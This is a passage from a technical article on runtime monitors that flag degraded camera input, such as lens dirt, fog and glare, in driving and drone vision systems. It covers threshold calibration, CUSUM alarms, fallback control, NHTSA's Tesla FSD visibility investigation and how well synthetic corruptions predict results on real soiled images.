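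If accepting an error is ten times as bad as rejecting a right answer, the limit is 1/11, or 9.1%. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the system should accept the clean frames, which have an 8% error rate, and reject the dirty ones, which have a 24% error rate. A sentinel that only recognises dirt would do this well. Guérin and colleagues mention a related definition, in which a set of images is out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a limit that the user chooses. This definition is unambiguous once the user has chosen the limit, but it describes a set rather than a single image, and it changes with the model.

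A sentinel that flags unusual images also needs no error labels. A developer can fit it on the training images alone, run it before the detector, and keep it when the detector changes. Labels are hardest to get for the rare conditions in which an alarm matters most. But these are mainly reasons to build a sentinel this way. Guérin and colleagues reply that test datasets normally come with labels and that running the model on them is easy, so evaluators have no reason to use a substitute target.

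Anthony and colleagues defend the substitute on other grounds, arguing that some changes in appearance produce images nobody should expect the model to handle, and that its predictions on them should be discarded as unreliable. They describe a continuum from harmless corruptions to damage that makes the task impossible, with no agreed point where a model should reject an image rather than be robust to the change. Thick mud on the lens that hides the road ahead would be near the impossible end. A correct prediction there may be luck, so discarding it does little harm.

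Dario and colleagues add that corrupted images are rare in practice, so a high rejection rate for them is acceptable. This holds for the corrupted images themselves: if 1% of images had mild noise, rejecting all of them would discard correct answers on about 0.7% of images. But the input monitor also rejects 19% of the ordinary images, the other 99%, almost independently of whether the detector is right. Those rejections don't become less frequent when corruption is rare. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors still leave availability too low for safety-critical use.

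Under the cost rule, mild corruptions may not justify an alarm. The runway detector is wrong on 24.2% of images in light fog and 20.2% of ordinary ones. Rejecting only the foggy images makes sense if an accepted error is between about 3.1 and 4.0 times as bad as a rejected right answer. Below that range the system should accept both kinds of image, and above it the detector isn't good enough to use even on ordinary ones. Under heavy noise the detector is wrong on 81.6% of images, so rejecting them all makes sense even if a rejected right answer is four times as bad as an accepted error.

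## From score to action: thresholds, video and fallback

Developers usually set the threshold τ by deciding how many false alarms they can accept on clean video. A false alarm here means any alarm on a clean frame, even if the monitored model is wrong about that frame.

### Quantiles and conformal p-values

The developer scores n clean frames that played no part in fitting the sentinel. For a false-alarm rate of α = 5%, τ is the 95% quantile, the value that 95% of these scores do not exceed. A conformal p-value does the same job with a small correction for the size of the sample:

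p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

The sentinel raises an alarm when p(x) ≤ α. If 11 of 999 calibration frames score at least as high as a new frame, p is 12/1,000 = 0.012, which raises an alarm at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.01.

If the new frame is clean and exchangeable with the calibration frames, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely, then thresholding the p-value at α gives a false alarm with probability at most α. This is because the new frame is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, and only the top 50 set off an alarm at 5%. The guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the sentinel. Even a sentinel that returned random numbers would satisfy it, because it covers only false alarms.

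The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. For 95% of sets of 999 independent frames, the long-run false-alarm rate would lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%. Because p can't fall below 1/(n + 1), a target rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 calibration frames. With fewer, the sentinel would never raise an alarm.

A camera running at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. A false-alarm rate of 5% means 1,800 false alarms an hour, and a rate of 0.01% means about four.

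Neither rate bounds the chance of at least one false alarm during a drive. If frames were independent, a ten-minute drive of 6,000 frames with a 0.01% false-alarm rate per frame would have a 45% chance of at least one. Real frames are not independent, and Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, point out that existing conformal methods gave no joint guarantee over the correlated inputs of one trajectory. Calibrating on drives instead of frames is a simple way to get such a guarantee for false alarms. The developer records the highest score in each of 99 clean drives and sets τ to the fifth-highest of these maxima. A new clean drive, if exchangeable with the others, then has at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. However, the threshold is higher than with per-frame calibration, and each drive adds only one calibration point, however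 long it is.

### When clean conditions drift

Exchangeability fails when clean frames on the road differ from the clean frames in the calibration set. For example, a developer may calibrate in summer, and a customer may later drive into low winter sun. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed and winter raises them all by the same amount.

| False-alarm rate at calibration | Alarmed frames an hour | After a rise of half a standard deviation | After a rise of one standard deviation |
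|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 4,540 | 9,340 |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 23 | 118 |

The stricter threshold still gives far fewer false alarms, but its false-alarm rate increases about 33-fold when clean scores rise by one standard deviation, compared with fivefold for the lenient threshold. A fall in clean scores is harder to notice because it makes both false alarms and alarms on dirty frames rarer.

Recalibrating on recent video corrects for the season but can hide dirt that builds up slowly. A film of road grime that thickens over weeks may never set off an alarm, so each day's slightly dirtier frames enter the calibration set and count as clean from then on. Excluding frames that set off an alarm, as Ma and colleagues' surveillance monitor does, protects against sudden dirt but not gradual buildup. To catch that, a developer can also keep a fixed set of frames from when the lens was new and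 compare the recent frames with it.

### Alarms in a row

Waiting for more evidence should filter out some false alarms, because a passing shadow lasts only a few frames while mud stays until something removes it. The simplest rule is to warn only after k alarms in a row.

How much this helps depends on how alarms cluster. In both the middle and last columns of the table, 5% of clean frames set off an alarm. Frames are independent in the middle column, while in the last column an alarm on one frame is followed by an alarm on the next with probability 0.9, because the odd-looking building that caused the first is still in view.

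| Alarms in a row needed | Warnings an hour, independent frames | Warnings an hour, correlated frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 180 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 146 |
| 10 | almost none | 70 |
| 30 | almost none | 8.5 |

Each unbroken run of alarms counts as one warning. Requiring three alarms in a row cuts warnings 400-fold if frames are independent, but by only 19% if they are correlated. With correlated frames, the car has to wait 30 frames, or three seconds, to get down to 8.5 warnings an hour. A developer who tested the rule on shuffled images would expect the independent-frame results in the middle column.

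The rule also discards evidence, because every frame without an alarm restarts the count. If thin mud sets off an alarm on 60% of frames, independently, the average wait is 9 frames for three alarms in a row but 411 frames, or 41 seconds, for ten in a row.

### A cumulative sum, step by step

A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up small amounts of evidence instead of counting alarms. It works on the raw scores:

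1. Standardise each score with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of clean scores: Z = (s − μ)/σ.
2. Subtract an allowance d, so that ordinary frames contribute a negative amount on average.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to 0 if it becomes negative: C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + Z_t − d).
4. Warn when C_t exceeds a limit h.

Developers often set d to half the smallest rise in the score worth detecting. In an example with d = 0.5 and h = 4, a shadow raises the score sharply in one frame, and mud raises it slightly in every frame.

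| Frame | Shadow: Z | Shadow: C | Mud: Z | Mud: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The mud triggers a warning on the sixth frame, and the shadow never triggers one. A single-frame threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate on normally distributed scores would be Z = 1.64, which would flag the shadow and miss every muddy frame.

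Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays the warning. The last column uses a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed scores.

| Limit h | Delay for the mud above | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 8 | 1.2 seconds | 32 minutes |
| 12 | 1.8 seconds | 29 hours |

With independent frames, each extra 0.6 seconds of waiting makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer. The trade-off is much worse for correlated video. If the random part of each score has a correlation of 0.9 with that of the previous frame, the variance of a long sum is 19 times as large as with independent frames. As a rough guide, h and the delay then have to grow by a similar factor to keep false alarms as rare. The developer should therefore choose h by running the detector on hours of unbroken clean video, not from the formula.

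CUSUM also can't distinguish dirt from other lasting changes. A long tunnel or a snow-covered road raises the score in every frame, just as mud does. Accumulating the score over frames filters out brief disturbances, even harmful ones.

### STREAM-OOD on New York traffic cameras

In *STREAM-OOD*, a 2026 CVPR workshop paper, Khalili, Bardey and Smyth tested CUSUM and several alternatives on 1,440 hours of video from traffic cameras at 30 New York City intersections. About half of the video (701 hours) shows abnormal conditions, such as rain, construction work and rare vehicles, in 679 separate events. The researchers also altered some of the video to imitate a tilted camera or a partly covered lens.

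Khalili and colleagues' own detector keeps a probability for each possible time since the last change in conditions. Its main setting is the hazard, the probability that a new change begins in the current frame. Older detectors of this kind use a constant hazard, such as 0.01, but this one computes it with a small network. The network's inputs are the standardised score, its change since the previous frame, a moving average, and the state of a gate that limits updates to the clean reference during long abnormal spells.

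| Method | Delay | False alarms an hour | Separate alerts per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Constant hazard of 0.01 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Tuned constant hazard | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Learned hazard | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The learned hazard did best on every measure. The researchers trained it on 20 intersections and tested it on the other 10 to check that it had not memorised particular intersections. Delay rose only from 3.0 to 3.2 and false alarms from 1.6 to 1.7 an hour.

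Even the best rate, 1.6 false alerts an hour, is high for a warning that someone has to act on. At that rate, the 739 hours of normal video would produce about 1,180 false alerts, more than the 679 real events. Normal conditions also make up a far larger share of a typical camera's operating time than of this dataset.

The delays are hard to interpret because Khalili and colleagues define delay in frames but give no unit in the table. They also count a missed event's full length as its delay. The shortest events last about three minutes, or 1,800 frames at ten frames a second, so an average delay of three frames over all 679 events would allow only one miss. Either the detector misses almost no events, or the table uses a unit longer than a frame. The dataset is private, so outsiders can't settle this by repeating the test. The averages also pool covered lenses with rain and construction.

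No choice of hazard removes the trade between delay and false alarms. Khalili and colleagues give a lower limit for the average delay of any detector whose false-alarm probability ε is small:

average delay ≥ log(1/ε) / D

D measures how different the abnormal scores are from the clean ones (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For independent, normally distributed scores that rise by δ standard deviations, it equals δ²/2. With ε = 0.01%, dirt that raises scores by 1.2 standard deviations takes at least 13 frames to detect, while dirt that raises them by 0.2 takes at least 460, or 46 seconds at ten frames a second. If a small patch of mud barely moves the score, a cleverer rule for combining frames can't detect it in time, so the developer needs a better score.

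### A fallback that works without the camera

An early warning is useful only if the machine has something safe to do next. Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier designs for assuming that a safe action is always available. A delivery drone that lands as soon as its vision fails may come down in a tree or on a road. Their method, Fallback-Safe MPC, makes the drone plan a safe fallback before it needs one. It extends model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, and then plans again.

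The designers start with a limit on how wrong the vision system may be. If x_t is the machine's true state at time t and x̂_t the estimate from its camera, the error is e_t = x_t − x̂_t. The estimate counts as reliable while

‖A e_t‖∞ ≤ b

The matrix A sets how heavily each kind of error counts, b is the limit, and the double bars with ∞ mean the largest component. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the components are its sideways distance from the centreline and its heading. If the sideways limit is 1 metre and the runway extends 20 metres to each side, the controller keeps the estimated position within 19 metres of the centre, so ordinary errors can't put the aircraft on the grass. A limit of 5 metres would leave only 15 metres to steer in on each side, while a very small limit would trigger the fallback for errors the system could easily have tolerated.

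The controller also needs a recovery set, the states in which the machine can stay safe without its vision system. For the drone, this means being at rest on the ground. At every step, the controller makes two plans. The first pursues the task using the camera's estimates. The second must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only measurements that the designers trust even when vision fails, such as those from motion sensors. The controller changes the first plan only as much as needed to keep the second one available.

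An out-of-distribution detector determines when the machine switches to its fallback. It can't measure the error e_t, because the true state is unknown during operation, so it uses its anomaly score to predict when the error has passed the limit. Sinha and colleagues assume nothing about how good this score is. They calibrate the threshold on recorded trials that include such failures, so that the detector catches them with high probability over a whole run. With a poor score, the machine falls back more often than necessary, which reduces availability but not safety. Clean frames alone aren't enough for this calibration, because they contain no examples of the failures the detector has to catch.

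In Sinha and colleagues' runway simulation, a network trained on clear mornings estimates the aircraft's position. Rain starts twenty seconds into each run, the estimates degrade at once, and without a fallback the aircraft leaves the runway in all 20 runs. They report that with the full method, the aircraft stayed safe and rarely used the fallback unnecessarily. Calibration took orders of magnitude fewer samples than training the vision network. All the evidence comes from simulation, and a developer applying the method to lens dirt would have to run calibration trials with dirty lenses.

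A recovery set is harder to find for a car. Wheel and motion sensors still work when mud covers the camera, but they don't detect other vehicles. A car parked on the hard shoulder may be in a recovery set, but one stopped in a live lane is not, because a lorry can hit it from behind. The controller would have to keep a clear stretch of shoulder within reach and check that it is clear while the camera still works.

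Many cars instead rely on the driver, who needs time to respond. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a car travels 54 metres during a detection delay of 1.8 seconds. It covers another 45 metres if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and 64 more while braking at 7 m/s². If a stationary car is less than 163 metres away when the view degrades, the warning comes too late to prevent a collision, even if the alarm works as designed.

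### Perception errors and harmful decisions

Under a limit like b, small errors count as harmless because the controller can correct for them. Object detection errors can also be judged by their effect on driving. Missing a van parked in a side street leaves the car's path unchanged, but placing a cyclist half a metre too far to the right can be dangerous when the car overtakes her. Correct perception can also lead to harm, for example when a car detects that its lens is dirty and brakes hard in front of a lorry.

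Recorded images can't show any of this, because the recording stays the same whatever the system decides. In a closed-loop test, a simulator or a real machine carries out each decision, which affects the next camera image. SelfOracle (Stocco et al., 2020) applies a sentinel in this setting, tracking an autoencoder's error over time to predict when a simulated self-driving car is about to misbehave, for example by leaving the road. Since the goal is to predict misbehavior, a wrong output that the car recovers from needs no alarm. An alarm one second before a crash is too late if the fallback needs two seconds to act.

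Closed-loop tests can also search for harmful conditions. *SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) starts from 175 image perturbations in 15 categories, each with its own levels of intensity. These allow about 15,000 pairs, too many to simulate one by one, so a genetic algorithm generates combinations by repeatedly mixing and altering earlier ones. The program applies each chosen combination to every frame of a drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, and records any hazards.

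Some perturbations caused errors or collisions on their own. Condensed water on the camera lens made the detector report an object that wasn't there, which could cause needless braking. In other runs, the car hit a fallen tree that the detector had missed, and a pedestrian in heavy smoke. Combining perturbations created additional hazards. In one example, the detector found a pedestrian under either of two perturbations alone, but the two together led to a hazard even at lower intensity. The order in which the program applied the perturbations also affected the result.

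A detector with this weakness would pass a test that adds one corruption at a time. But a search for failures shows only that a failure is possible, not how often it would happen on the road. Ferreira and colleagues also tested only one type of detector, YOLOv6, on variations of a single traffic scenario, and looked for failures of the detector, not of a sentinel.

To measure what a sentinel adds, the tester can run each simulated drive twice from the same starting point, once with the alarms connected to the fallback and once without. Suppose that 30 of 200 muddy drives end in a crash when the car ignores the alarms and 12 when it acts on them. That is 18 fewer crashes, but comparing each pair of drives may show that the fallback prevented 21 and caused 3 new ones, perhaps by stopping in a live lane. Those 3 would point to a fault in the fallback that a better score would not fix. The tester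 also needs the same comparison on clean drives, where the fallback can only delay the car or cause new crashes.

### Tesla's degradation detection system

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software provides the most detailed public record of a sentinel on real roads. The sentinel is FSD's degradation detection system, and the fallback is the driver.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2.4 million vehicles after reports of four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another led to a reported injury.

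When NHTSA closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it had reviewed, warnings were absent or came just before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system missed the degradation or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

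NHTSA upgraded the case the same day to engineering analysis EA26002, which adds later model years and will examine six more recent incidents. According to its opening document, Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to the regulator in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

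These crashes can't be used to calculate an alarm rate. They came to NHTSA's attention because something went wrong, and a warning that prevented a crash wouldn't appear in crash reports. The crash count may also be too low, since Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing information, with a reply due by 12 August. It requests the threshold and the counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the detection software, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks how many training, validation and test examples show fog, glare or dust. Tesla has made updates since April 2023 that reduced false detections and the needless braking they caused, and NHTSA asks what trade-offs these involved, including any rise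 in missed detections. It also requests monthly mileage for each driving mode, to relate the crashes to distance driven.

Several of NHTSA's questions concern what happens after the system has recognised a problem. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and has asked for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. Based on the circumstances of the nine crashes, the agency thinks drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to step in. A less prominent alert could contribute to that even if detection were perfect, and tests of the sentinel's score would not reveal this effect.

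The case concerns glare, fog and airborne dust, not dirt on the lens. The July letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", and gives general rain as an example of what wipers may clear. Its only mention of blocked cameras is in a question about a December 2024 update that improved camera cleaning and the handling of occlusions. The investigation therefore provides no evidence about how often Tesla's system recognises mud.

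NHTSA has not found a defect either. Its letter refers throughout to an "alleged defect", and an engineering analysis is a stage of investigation that may not lead to a recall. In late October 2026, Digital Trends described the investigation in the present tense and reported neither a recall over the visibility warnings nor an end to the case.

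## Whether synthetic corruptions stand in for real dirty cameras

The crashes in NHTSA's files happened in real glare, fog and dust, but most tests of sentinels use clean images that a program has altered. Calling these altered images realistic may mean that they look real to a person, that the monitored model fails on them as it does on real soiling, or that competing sentinels rank in the same order on altered images as on really soiled ones.

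Teams usually run synthetic tests to choose between sentinels, so the ranking matters most for validation. If synthetic mud is easier than real mud and inflates every score without changing the ranking, the team still picks the right sentinel and can measure its alarm rate later on a small set of real photographs, but if a different sentinel ranks first on real mud, the team installs the wrong one.

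### Why looking at the images is not enough

To check the realism of Occluded nuScenes, Kumar and colleagues looked at samples of each corruption and judged that the damage looked natural. They also took the falling scores of three driving systems as confirmation that the corruptions imitate sensor disturbances. A black rectangle would lower those scores too, so the drop shows only that the images are hard for those systems. The researchers acknowledge that the corruptions don't fully replicate real degradation.

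Uřičář and colleagues tested appearance more formally by asking people to tell real soiling from generated soiling. Non-experts could not, but people who worked with soiling data sometimes could, because a pattern was new to them or its texture was blurry. Yet when the team trained a soiling detector only on generated images, its accuracy on real ones was 47.4%, compared with 74.0% after training on as many real images. The team attributes the gap to limited diversity in the generated images. People judging one image at a time could not have noticed this lack of variety.

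A synthetic corruption can also look unrealistic and still be a useful stand-in for the real one. In a study of weather corruptions described below, synthetic snow looked clearly different from real snow, yet networks that performed well on one usually performed well on the other.

### Traces of the program

In the dirt formula of Occluded nuScenes, a pixel of value 120 can drop to exactly 0. A real dirty lens rarely produces a large patch of exact zeros, because dirt scatters some light into the camera and the sensor adds noise. A sentinel that reacts to flat black patches could therefore do well on the synthetic images but miss real mud that looks dark brown and noisy in an image. A sentinel could similarly rely on the hard edges of the synthetic masks.

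The sham corruption described earlier, which runs the generator with no dirt, can't reveal these cues because it produces no clipping and no mask edge. A better check is to run a deliberately crude detector that counts the pixels equal to 0 or measures the sharpest straight edge in the frame. If it separates clean from corrupted images about as well as the sentinels do, the test is too easy to rank the sentinels.

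Material added to an image can also be too perfect. *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow* (2018) describes how computer-generated objects in real photographs looked unnaturally clean until programmers imitated the camera's flaws. To check for this problem with synthetic dirt, the tester can blur the mask, add sensor noise after the dirt, and repeat the test. If a sentinel's score then drops sharply, the sentinel was probably relying on traces left by the generator.

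### Dirt that the model has already seen

Many developers train vision models on corrupted images to make them more robust. A test that uses the same corruption will underestimate the errors that real dirt causes. Uřičář and colleagues trained one segmentation network on clean images and another on images with generated soiling, then tested each network on both kinds of image. The scores are mean IoU in percent.

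| Dataset | Training images | Clean test | Soiled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoodScape | Clean | 56.6 | 34.8 |
| WoodScape | Soiled | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| Cityscapes | Clean | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| Cityscapes | Soiled | 35.5 | 38.0 |

On WoodScape, training on soiled images cuts the loss from 21.8 points to 3.9. On Cityscapes, the network trained on soiled images does better on soiled images than on clean ones. Dirt doesn't add information about a street, so this network has probably adapted to the generator's images. Some of the improvement may carry over to real dirt, but an experiment that uses one generator for both training and testing can't show how much.

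This also distorts a test of the sentinel. A model trained on the generator's mud makes few errors on it, so most alarms reject correct answers and the sentinel looks useless. On real mud, the same model might fail often, and the same alarms might be valuable. If the sentinel was trained on the generated dirt instead, it looks better than it is.

Small libraries of dirt patterns cause a less obvious overlap between tuning and test data. Suppose a generator has 50 mud masks and picks one at random for each of 1,000 tuning images and 1,000 test images. Every mask in the test set will almost certainly have appeared during tuning, even if no street scene appears twice. The tester should therefore divide the masks between tuning and test before generating any images. Separate datasets can also share patterns. DirtyGAN and the soiling patterns in Occluded nuScenes both take their shapes from WoodScape,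 so a team that tunes on one and tests on the other could still reuse the same outlines.

### What comes with real mud

Mud often reaches a camera as spray from a wet road, so rain, reflections and low winter sun may appear in the same image. Adding synthetic mud to a sunny frame leaves out these conditions. The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues applies at most one fault to each frame, although three of its camera routines combine two causes. A sentinel may handle mud and glare separately but still fail when sunlight makes the mud glow.

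Real mud also changes the exposure when a camera sets it automatically. Possenti and colleagues add their faults after the camera's internal processing, so the exposure stays the same. If mud blocks 30% of the light and the camera restores the original average brightness, the exposure rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Bright parts of the scene that the mud doesn't cover can then turn pure white. The detector may miss a cyclist there, and a synthetic test at normal exposure would not reproduce that error.

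Possenti and colleagues leave a comparison with real bad-weather recordings to future work and advise that fault detectors trained on synthetic faults be validated on real degraded data.

### Problems in the real soiling data

Real images can also make a flawed reference. Beránek and colleagues inspected the 5,000 soiling images that Valeo had published with WoodScape and found that the supplied training and test sets overlap, because the cameras recorded runs of seven or eight consecutive frames and frames from the same run appear in both sets. If the frames were split at random, with 80% for training, a test frame from a run of seven would have only a 0.006% chance of having none of the other six in the training set. A detector can do well on such a test by memorizing the scene and its dirt.

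They made a new split that keeps the frames from each run together, with 4,503 images for training and 497 for testing. Each run has seven or eight frames, so the test set contains only about 66 independent runs.

The labels also contain errors and inconsistencies. Beránek and colleagues found clear errors in 685 images, such as annotations that stop partway across the dirt. Another 519 had an unclear boundary between "transparent" and "semi-transparent" soiling, and in about 1,375 the annotators had labelled the same scene differently on different occasions. The strictest cleaned subset keeps only about a third of the labelled pixels. The researchers cleaned the training and validation images but used the same uncleaned test set for every comparison, so part of a network's measured accuracy may be agreement with faulty labels. Five of the nine networks they compared scored between 93.0%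 and 94.0%, and their order is uncertain because there were so few runs and the test labels are flawed.

The dirt also isn't typical of ordinary driving. Engineers put it on the lenses, and only 39% of the labelled pixels are clear. A sentinel that does well on mostly dirty images may still miss a spot covering 2% of the frame. Because the images have no clean counterparts, we can't tell from them which of the model's errors the dirt caused.

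### Do models fail on the same images?

In 2020, Taori and colleagues reported that image classifiers' robustness to synthetic changes in images carried over weakly, if at all, to natural changes. Two later studies of segmentation networks were more favourable, but both concern weather and neither includes lens dirt.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks trained on Cityscapes. They compared the networks' scores on ACDC's real bad-weather images with their scores under the 15 corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich, at the middle severity. The Pearson correlation was 0.759 for the average over all corruptions, where 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no linear relation. The correlation varied widely between individual corruptions.

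| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. A corruption's name is therefore a poor guide to which real condition it can stand in for, and a routine called "mud" needs its own evidence that it can stand in for real mud. The results of Agnihotri and colleagues don't support dropping real images for fog and night, although they conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall and that testers need not collect real images of the conditions these corruptions imitate.

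Any such correlation arises partly because some networks are better than others at everything. To measure this effect, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2024), also checked how well scores on ordinary Cityscapes images predict scores in real bad conditions. They tested 40 networks trained only on Cityscapes. They made the synthetic images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which generated new street scenes to fit existing Cityscapes labels and a prompt such as "snow".

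| Real condition | Correlation with clean scores | Correlation with synthetic scores |
|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 |

The synthetic images predicted no better than the clean ones for Indian roads and fog. They helped most for night images, where scores on clean images predicted poorly. A team whose cameras have mild lens dirt should make the same comparison, because a clean test set might rank its models just as well.

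The correlation also depends on the generator. For real fog, a physics-based simulator raised it from 0.77 to 0.82, and a larger version of Stable Diffusion raised it to 0.89. Agnihotri and colleagues' 0.349 came from a much simpler fog effect, although they also tested a different set of networks.

These correlations are easier to achieve when the networks differ greatly. Loiseau and colleagues show seven networks whose real scores at night range from 11.8% to 40.2%, and almost any reasonable test would separate the ends of that range. But two of the seven scored 16.3% and 16.6%, and a correlation of 0.85 across all the networks gives little assurance about which of those two is better.

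### Do sentinels keep their order?

Loiseau and colleagues also tested OOD scores on unfamiliar objects that the generator painted into Cityscapes scenes. For each network, they measured how well a score detected the painted objects and how well it detected real ones in another dataset. When the score was entropy, the AUROC values on painted and real objects had a correlation across the networks of 0.84 with 656 images that people had selected for realism, and 0.63 with all 23,040 generated images. For a score based on the highest logit, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.76.

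Here, inspecting the images and removing those with odd colours or half-finished objects did make the results more realistic. But each correlation compares networks using one fixed score, while someone choosing a sentinel needs to compare scores on one monitored network. A high correlation across networks doesn't guarantee one across scores, because a score that exploits the generator's traces could improve equally on every network. It would then rank higher among the scores without changing the order of the networks.

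The driving benchmark by Keser and colleagues includes a small comparison of synthetic and real conditions. Their Grounding DINO sentinel beat their CLIP sentinel on dense synthetic fog and synthetic raindrops, but CLIP did better in real fog and real rain. The real rain left no drops on the lens, and nobody had matched the density of the real and synthetic fog, so the reversal may not be due to the images being synthetic. Still, a team that chose between the two sentinels using the synthetic results would have picked the weaker one for real fog and rain.

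### Random dirt and deliberately placed patterns

Even if synthetic mud looked exactly like real mud, the results would apply only to the kind of dirt the generator draws. If a program places patches at random, the average error rate is an estimate for randomly placed patches. Tyres throw real mud up from particular directions, so it lands unevenly, and the tester has to match where it lands before the average applies to typical driving.

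An average is also a poor guide to rare patterns that are unusually harmful. Suppose one pattern in 10,000 makes a detector miss a cyclist in plain view. A test with 1,000 random patterns has about a 90% chance of including none of these. If the detector has no failures in 1,000 independent trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate under random dirt is below about 0.3%. That limit doesn't apply when someone places a pattern on purpose, because the pattern isn't drawn at random.

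The term "worst case" can hide this difference. Agnihotri and colleagues use it for a network's lowest score among 15 corruption types, which correlated with real-weather scores slightly better than its average across all 15 did. Each score is an average over many images, so the lowest identifies the most damaging type of corruption but not the most damaging example of it.

A safety report should state whether its claims cover ordinary use, tampering, or both. Tests with random dirt can support claims about ordinary use if the sampling matches those conditions. Resistance to tampering needs a separate assessment with its own assumptions about who might interfere with the camera, and a good average result on random dirt should not count as evidence for it.

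### A transfer test with soiled windows

A team can directly measure how well its synthetic results hold for real dirty cameras by photographing the same scenes through clean and dirty windows. In *Rainy screens*, Porav, Musat and colleagues (2020) built an indoor setup that does this with water. They displayed labelled street images on a high-resolution monitor and photographed them through a tilted glass pane, first dry and then wetted by spray nozzles. Software aligned each photograph with the original image, so the original labels still applied.

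A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes scored a mean IoU of 0.79 on the original images, 0.71 on photographs of them taken from a screen through dry glass, and 0.18 on those taken through wet glass. Without the dry photographs, the researchers would have blamed water for the whole loss of 0.61, although photographing the screen caused 0.08 of it.

The rig has its own gaps. The room was dark, so no sunlight struck the drops from the side, and the glass stood 15 centimetres from the lens, where drops are much sharper than dirt on the lens itself. When Porav and colleagues used these photographs to train a network that removes rain, it handled sharp drops in another team's outdoor pictures adequately but did badly on blurred ones. They proposed a moving roll of clear film for collecting real mud and showed one muddy example, but did not run the experiment. A dirty-camera test can use the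 same idea with these steps:

1. Prepare several windows for each dirt type, such as dust, dried mud, wet mud, salt and water. Let some collect dirt on a moving car instead of applying it all by hand.
2. Mount each window where the camera's own cover sits. Photograph labelled static scenes through clean glass, dirty glass and clean glass again, to check that the light hasn't changed. Include low sun and wet roads, and leave automatic exposure on.
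3. Map each window's attenuation *a* and scattered light *b*, for instance with the striped-sheet method from the section on generators.
4. Make two synthetic copies of every clean photograph. For the first, apply the measured maps. For the second, let the generator draw its own dirt with the same coverage and opacity.
5. Freeze the model and the sentinels, set each threshold on separate clean photographs, and run everything on the real and synthetic sets.

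Comparing results on the two copies with results on the real photographs helps to locate a fault. If only the generator's copy gives different results, the generator draws the wrong patterns. If the measured-map copy gives different results, the formula or a later processing step is wrong.

The team should then compare which kinds of errors the detector makes, as well as how many. A detector might miss 15% of cyclists in both the real and synthetic sets, but for different reasons. Under synthetic mud, most of the missed cyclists might be behind the patches, while under real mud many might be in plain view but washed out by scattered light. A sentinel that detects blocked areas would catch the first kind of failure but not the second.

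To compare the sentinels, the team can rank them by how well they pick out the model's errors within the soiled images. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings of n sentinels:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between sentinel i's two ranks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed. The scores in this invented example are AUROC for errors.

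| Sentinel | Synthetic dirt | Rank | Real dirt | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 0.82 | 2 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.75 | 3 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.70 | 4 | 0.66 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.62 | 5 | 0.58 | 5 | 0 |

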